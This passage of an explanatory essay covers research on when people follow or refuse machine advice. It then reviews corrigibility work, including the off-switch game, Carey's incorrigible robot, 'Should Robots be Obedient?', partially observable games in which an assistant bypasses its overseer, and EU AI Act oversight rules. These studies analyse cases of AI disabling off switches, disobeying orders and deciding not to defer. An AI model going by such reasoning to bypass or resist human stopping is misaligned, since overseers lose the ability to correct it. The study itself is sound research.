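| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

With such small groups, only the difference between 6 and 1 is statistically significant. The hints may also have misled pilots. The tool used red to mark slightly wet runways at some of the other airports, and several pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they knew the runways were fine. The colour coding was meant partly to explain the tool's reasoning, but it only showed how each airport did on the tool's criteria. Pilots could not tell from the colours that the criteria left out traffic.

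Only two of the eight pilots who had recommendations without hints avoided Hanover, and both had set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options first. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) reports a similar result for people with no special training. Two groups of 90 people decided online whether to land a probe on Mars. The advice they received was always right for one group and right 60% of the time for the other. Those who saw information about the conditions before judging the landing were better at recognising when the advice was wrong. But neither the Mars task nor the Hamburg closure put people under time pressure, and it is harder to get people to think first when they have only 15 seconds left.

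Preparing before the emergency may help avoid this problem. In another of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. Pilots with both hints and recommendations chose an airport 82 seconds faster on average than pilots with recommendations alone, though the statistical evidence for the difference is weak. Many of them had already picked the nearest airport in case something urgent happened, so they only needed the recommendation to confirm their plan.

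### Distrust of algorithms

Psychologists have also studied the opposite error. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still predicts better than a person. In one of their tasks, participants used admissions data to forecast how well business students would do.

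The same three researchers later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova repeated that test in 2023 and only partly confirmed the effect. Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that ordinary people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. People therefore sometimes avoid algorithms and sometimes favor them, depending on the task and on what they have seen the algorithm do.

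Giving people slight control over a machine's output also suits forecasts better than emergencies. Changing a forecast by two points usually does little damage, but in the F-16 tests a 0.3-second override could make a diving aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) suggests one reason for the conflicting results. Researchers have mostly found people too trusting in tasks where a knowable answer already exists, such as diagnosing a fault, and averse in forecasts of what people will do, where any method will often be wrong. A robot that points to an exit gives an answer of the first kind, because the exit is either there or not. Dodge's escape fire depended on a forecast of where two fires would go.

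De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, a computer tool gave staff a risk score from 1 to 20 and labelled the most serious cases as mandatory to investigate, though staff could decline with a supervisor's approval. A technical fault fed the tool wrong data, which made some of the scores and labels wrong. The researchers later recalculated what the tool should have displayed.

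Staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the rest. Staff did take the tool into account, because after it arrived they investigated 71% of the cases that qualified for the mandatory label, up from 58%.

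The staff still accepted most of the mistaken labels, though some of those families may have needed a visit anyway. A label counted as mistaken if it differed from the tool's corrected output, which could itself be wrong about a family. But the comparison shows that people resisted a faulty machine on the job, when real children were at risk.

The call screeners had advantages that the volunteers in the smoky building lacked. They heard the call, could look up the original records, and had time to read them. They had also done the job for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well, which is a good reason for screeners to keep practising decisions without it.

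### What explanations change

The hotline tool gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think reasons might have exposed the fault, or might have stopped staff from checking the original records. Other experiments give some support to both possibilities. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations made people in a simulated evacuation more likely to follow a robot when a crowd was going another way. In the used-car experiment described at the start, extra detail made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, and the nurses hardly used the notes.

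An explanation probably helps people judge advice only if they can check it against something else. "The other exit is blocked" is useful to someone who can see smoke on that side. If nobody can check it, a faulty robot giving the same reason would be just as persuasive.

Wagner wants evacuation robots to sound authoritative, so that people leave quickly, and to keep explanations short. He also wants developers to show that a robot does no harm before anyone installs it. Showing this would matter more for an authoritative robot, because people would also be more likely to follow its wrong instructions. He notes that announcements at the World Trade Center in 2001 told people who were leaving to go back to their desks.

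### Why people follow a robot and refuse a foreman

The earlier comparison of survival chances can explain both results without assuming that people are especially inclined to trust or distrust machines. A person accepts the strange action only if p, their belief that it works, is above a threshold that depends on how much they stand to gain or lose by accepting.

The figures in these two examples are invented. In a corridor with a little smoke, following the robot gives a 99% chance of survival if it is right and 95% if it is wrong, and the familiar exit gives 96%. The person should follow the robot if the probability that it is right is above 25%. On a hillside, lying down in the foreman's burned patch gives a 95% chance of survival if he is right and 5% if he is wrong, and running for the ridge seems to give 90%. The person should lie down only if the probability that the foreman is right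 is above about 94%. Someone who gives the robot and the foreman each a 60% chance of being right should follow the robot but run for the ridge.

The main difference between the two cases is visible danger. The men at Mann Gulch would have had to step through the edge of a fire to obey. People in the robot experiments faced no flames, and a wrong turn seemed to carry little risk.

People are also more likely to refuse advice when they have a strong expectation of their own. *Perception is Only Real When Shared* reports a game in which people could see a brick of the highest possible value, and a robot pointed to another brick that was hidden from them. They took the hidden brick only about 30% of the time. Rumsey was in a similar position because he could see the ridge, whereas the drone participants had only a faint memory of a picture to weigh against the robot's opinion.

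Practice and familiarity give people a trusted alternative to an unfamiliar action. Smokejumpers had learned that fires slow down at ridges, and airline pilots are used to obeying controllers. Most laboratory volunteers have no such alternative. People may also trust a machine to detect things more than they trust it to make moral judgments. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, participants often doubted that a computer could judge right and wrong.

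These experiments don't show how often people would refuse a machine that was right, because most of them test whether people catch a machine's errors. A person who refused every strange instruction would do very well in them, avoiding the dark room and keeping their first answer about the drone target, but would also have run past Dodge.

Zhang and colleagues tried to include advice that pilots would dislike, and their attempt shows how hard this is. Four pilots told them beforehand that, after the heart attack, they would rather fly to Faro or back to Tenerife than to Casablanca, so the researchers kept Casablanca as the tool's recommendation, expecting resistance. In the experiment, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca because it was about ten minutes closer, including seven of the eight who had information only.

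Going against a fleeing crowd is closer to a counterintuitive protective action, and the crossing climbs in the TCAS simulator runs are closer still. A fuller test would give people instructions that all look equally dangerous, some right and some wrong, and let them find evidence of which are right before time runs out. Researchers could then count how many lives would be lost by refusing as well as by obeying.

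## When a machine should obey an order to stop

The volunteers in those experiments had to decide whether to go along with a machine. Computer scientists have also studied the opposite choice, in which a machine is about to act and its designers must decide whether it should let a person stop it. Always obeying can be dangerous, because an F-16 that let a confused pilot roll out of every recovery would sometimes hit the ground.

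### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the problem to one decision. A robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It has an action in mind and three options:

- act at once, for example by disabling its off switch first;
- shut itself down; or
- tell the person what it plans and wait, so that the person can allow the action or switch the robot off.

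Let U be the action's value to the person, compared with shutting down, which counts as zero. The person knows U, and the robot has only a probability for each value it might take. If the robot acts, it can expect the average of U. If it waits for a rational person, that person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The result is then U or zero, whichever is higher. That is never less than U and never less than zero, so on average waiting can't do worse than acting or shutting down:

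E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm. The robot gains 4 by waiting even though it is fairly confident. At 99% it would still gain 0.2, and it would gain nothing only if it were certain.

The argument works because the person's decision carries information about U. If lightning were as likely to switch the robot off before a good action as before a bad one, the robot would have no reason to leave the switch exposed.

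It also assumes that the robot is already trying to serve the person, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a difficult open problem. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an uncertain machine might not defer because it might not value learning or might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the person. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

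### A person who makes mistakes

The same paper uses the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler cannot tell good driving from bad.

Let q be the share of good actions that the person refuses, and m the share of bad ones that the person allows. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the game to allow any pattern of human error, and by their method deferring in this example is worth

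8(1 − q) − 4m.

Acting is worth 4, so deferring is better when 2q + m is below 1. Wrong refusals count double because refusing every good action would lose 8, while allowing every bad one would lose only 4.

| The person | q | m | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Refuses half the good actions and all the bad ones | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Allows everything | 0 | 1 | 4 |
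| Errs as often as people in the used-car experiment | 0.28 | 0.61 | 3.3 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Refuses everything | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The used-car participants were judging prices, so their row shows only that fairly ordinary error rates can make deferring the worse choice.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead modelled human error by having the person allow an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a higher β means a more erratic person. When β is 10, the person in the example refuses 27% of good actions and allows 12% of bad ones, so the robot should wait. When β is 20, those figures rise to 38% and 27%, and the robot should act.

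Under that formula, the chance of an error falls as the stakes rise, so people seldom get important decisions wrong. Counterintuitive protective actions do not fit this pattern. People refuse them because they look deadly, so refusals may be most common where they do the most harm. The men who passed Dodge's burned patch were making a choice their lives depended on. Separate figures for q and m can describe such people, since q can be high however much the action is worth.

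### What waiting and stopping cost

The original game also assumes the robot can ask the human without penalty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showing that the main results depend on this assumption. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) examines how a penalty for sending a message changes the best strategy.

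If asking reduces the payoff by c, deferring is worth 8(1 − q) − 4m − c. Once c exceeds 4, the robot should not wait even for an overseer who never errs. Delay often does harm by making the action less useful. If the good outcome falls from +10 to +5 while the robot waits, deferring to a perfect overseer is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, the same as acting at once. In an F-16 dive, the delay could easily make the action worthless.

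Stopping can also do harm, which is easy to miss because the game sets the value of shutdown to zero. The +10 and −20 measure how much better or worse the action is than stopping. The harm from stopping may be as small as somebody going without coffee when a coffee robot shuts down, or as serious as a reactor core melting when emergency pumps shut down during a leak.

Suppose a good action is worth 100 more than stopping, instead of 10, and the other figures stay the same. Acting is then worth 76 and deferring is worth 80(1 − q) − 4m, so deferring is better only if 20q + m is below 1. A person who wrongly refuses more than one good action in 20 is therefore too unreliable to have the final say, even if they never allow a bad one. This is roughly the argument for letting a reactor's protective action run to completion.

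If the harm is much larger, letting the person override the machine gives the better result. With a bad outcome of −200 and a good one of +10, acting is worth −32 on average. Someone who stops every bad action and half the good ones raises that value to 4. An engineer therefore can't choose an override rule without estimating how bad it would be to allow a harmful action and how bad it would be to stop a good one.

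### A machine that is too sure of itself

These calculations all depend on the robot's own estimate that its action has a 0.8 probability of being good. With the cautious person, who refuses half the good actions and allows no bad ones, acting and deferring are both worth 4 if that estimate is right. If the true probability is 0.5, acting is worth −5 and deferring is worth 2.5. A robot that relied on its estimate and bypassed the person would then do 7.5 worse than one that deferred, and its own calculation would not show the error.

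This argument is a good reply to anyone who wants a confident machine to ignore a nervous person, but it leaves out the possibility that the machine is underconfident. If the true figure is 0.95, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring only 4.75. If 0.65 and 0.95 are equally likely, the average is still 0.8, and acting and deferring are again both worth 4. Uncertainty about the machine's confidence favours deferring only if the machine is more likely to be overconfident than underconfident.

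There is reason to expect the machine's estimate to be too high, especially when the action is strange. A machine that compares many possible actions and picks the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick one it has overestimated. If the case is unusual, there is also no long record of similar cases to check the machine's confidence against. An informed person's alarm is further evidence, and it should lower the estimate unless the machine has already allowed for how odd the action looks.

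Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how harmful overconfidence can be when a programming error causes it. CIRL is a wider framework in which a machine learns what a person wants, and the off-switch game is based on it. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth +2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, which makes the robot count the loss of 50 as a large gain.

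The faulty robot is certain that the risky action is good, so it treats an order to stop as uninformative and acts whatever anyone tells it. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so no strategy by the person can bring the average above zero.

Carey then supposes that the programmers force the robot to shut down on command, whatever it calculates. The person can order the safe action and press the button if the robot disobeys, a plan with an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The remedy fails if the robot can avoid situations in which the button works, as the faulty robot does in some of his examples. He argues for a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that still works when the rest of the program is wrong.

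The stick pusher's off button on the Colgan aircraft was roughly such a device, and so were the trim cutout switches on the 737 MAX, which worked whatever the faulty sensor reported. But Carey's shutdown state is harmless, whereas the Ethiopian Airlines pilots could not move the tail by hand after they used the switches.

### Whether robots should be obedient

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that receives a series of orders from a person. The robot's goal is to get the person what they want, but only the person knows what that is, and they sometimes give the wrong order. The paper compares a blindly obedient robot, which carries out every order, with one that uses the orders as clues to what the person wants and then does whatever seems to serve that best.

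The best robot of the second kind does at least as well on average as the obedient one, provided its model of the person is correct. It does better whenever the person is less than fully rational, but only by sometimes disobeying. In the simulations, it obeyed most orders at first and fewer as it learned. With a more erratic person, it took longer to learn what the person wanted but eventually gained more by disobeying.

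The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. The person then gives orders for reasons the robot cannot represent, and the robot treats sensible orders as mistakes. In the simulations, such a robot obeyed too little and could perform worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model was much safer, because the robot became more obedient and still outperformed a blindly obedient one in the long run.

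The flight-planning tool that recommended Hanover had this kind of gap, since it did not account for traffic. If it had controlled the aircraft and evaluated the pilots' orders by its own criteria, it would have classified a sensible choice of another airport as an error.

Milli and colleagues also tested a way for the robot to detect when its model is missing considerations. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless and checks how often it would have chosen the same actions itself after learning from a single order. With a good model, its choices should nearly always match the orders at that stage, so frequent mismatches suggest that the model is missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. This improved the results when considerations were missing and did not worsen the final results when none were.

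"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should "err on the side of obedience" until their models of what people want are better. That seems right for household tasks, where obeying the first ten orders does little harm, but an emergency may allow only one order. The simulated tasks were also independent of one another, so a bad order in one did not ruin the next, whereas after a pilot wrongly cancels an automatic recovery, there are no later orders to learn from. A machine for emergencies therefore has to go through its period of obedience beforehand, in simulators and test flights.

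### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the person has all the information the robot has. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption but keep the person perfectly rational. In their main example, an AI assistant has code that will delete some files. The person can observe which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant can observe which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

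| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from the question. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2, so the person agrees. The overall average is 1.

They can do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The person then knows that a question means newer code, so they refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. In the best plan, the assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time, even though this sometimes loses 1.

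Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can safely make every decision. When each side knows something the other doesn't, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When the person knows the whole number, the assistant asks about only one of the two kinds of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send a short message first can also make it defer less.

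The examples are small and deliberately chosen, and the researchers don't know how often such cases arise in practice. They also note that a payoff may leave out some things people want, perhaps including the ability to stop a machine, so the plan with the highest payoff is not always the one to build.

Still, information is often split this way in an emergency. An F-16's computer can calculate how many seconds are left before the aircraft hits the ground, and the pilot may know that another aircraft is flying alongside. If either could pass all its information to the other in time, the one that received it could safely decide alone. A dive is too short for that, so engineers have to decide beforehand which facts will matter most and whether the pilot or the computer is likely to have them.

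More recent work also avoids a single answer. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps, and its machine learns to ask when the risk is high and to act alone when that is safe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the duty to shut down only for specified circumstances, because other circumstances may call for different behaviour. It also drops an earlier requirement that a machine never cause people to shut it down, because a machine whose actions would lead to catastrophe might be right to encourage a shutdown.

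### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with the same problem for AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
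- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The words "safe state" matter most for emergencies. A machine that sorts job applications is safe when it stops, but some machines cannot stop safely in the middle of a protective action. For those, the article seems to require a procedure that makes the system safe before it stops, as when an automated car pulls over. It gives no rule for an override that would itself do harm, though the phrase "appropriate and proportionate" allows for delaying or limiting one.

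The article will apply to few of the machines described so far. The Act excludes military systems and leaves cars and civil aircraft to their own safety laws, which are supposed to take the Act's requirements into account later. It does cover AI that is a safety component in electricity supply or road traffic management, and AI that ranks emergency calls or dispatches firefighters.

Makers also have longer to comply than the Act first allowed. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as emergency dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate.

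### Whether human oversight works

Rules like these assume that people can oversee automated systems. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world and concluded that this assumption is mostly wrong. The survey covered Washington State's requirement for "meaningful human review" of important decisions based on facial recognition, and documents on the Allegheny County child-protection tool.

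Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies require. He adds that the policies make matters worse, because an agency can justify using a poor algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. The agency and the vendor can then blame that person when something goes wrong.

One can object that a checker can be useful without being reliable. In the off-switch example, a person who stops 30% of good actions and allows 30% of bad ones still raises the value from 4 to 4.4. The Allegheny call screeners also caught some of their tool's mistakes, though they accepted many others.

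Green's second argument still holds despite this objection. Suppose an agency uses a machine whose actions are good only half the time, and relies on the same checker to stop the bad ones. Using the machine is then worth 0.5 × 10 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 20 × 0.3 = 0.5, barely better than not having it. If the checker lets through 40% of the bad actions instead of 30%, the value falls to −0.5. That is far better than the −5 from using the machine without a checker, but it is worse than not using the machine at all, so the agency should not have bought it.

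Green wrote about judges and officials deciding what to do with an algorithm's prediction, so the argument may apply less to someone with a stop button, who can see some machines going wrong. But that person has to be watching, and the operator in Tempe wasn't.

The AI Act requires more than a person in the loop. Makers must design for oversight, and organisations using the systems must assign it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties should help, but Article 14 does not specify how often an overseer must catch a mistake for the oversight to count as effective. People who are told about overreliance may also still be unable to avoid it.

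Green would still allow government algorithms and human oversight, but he wants an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. Emergency machines would need similar evidence, including how often people stop the machine when it is right. Aviation regulators already review a system before it flies, but the 737 MAX passed that review on mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond.
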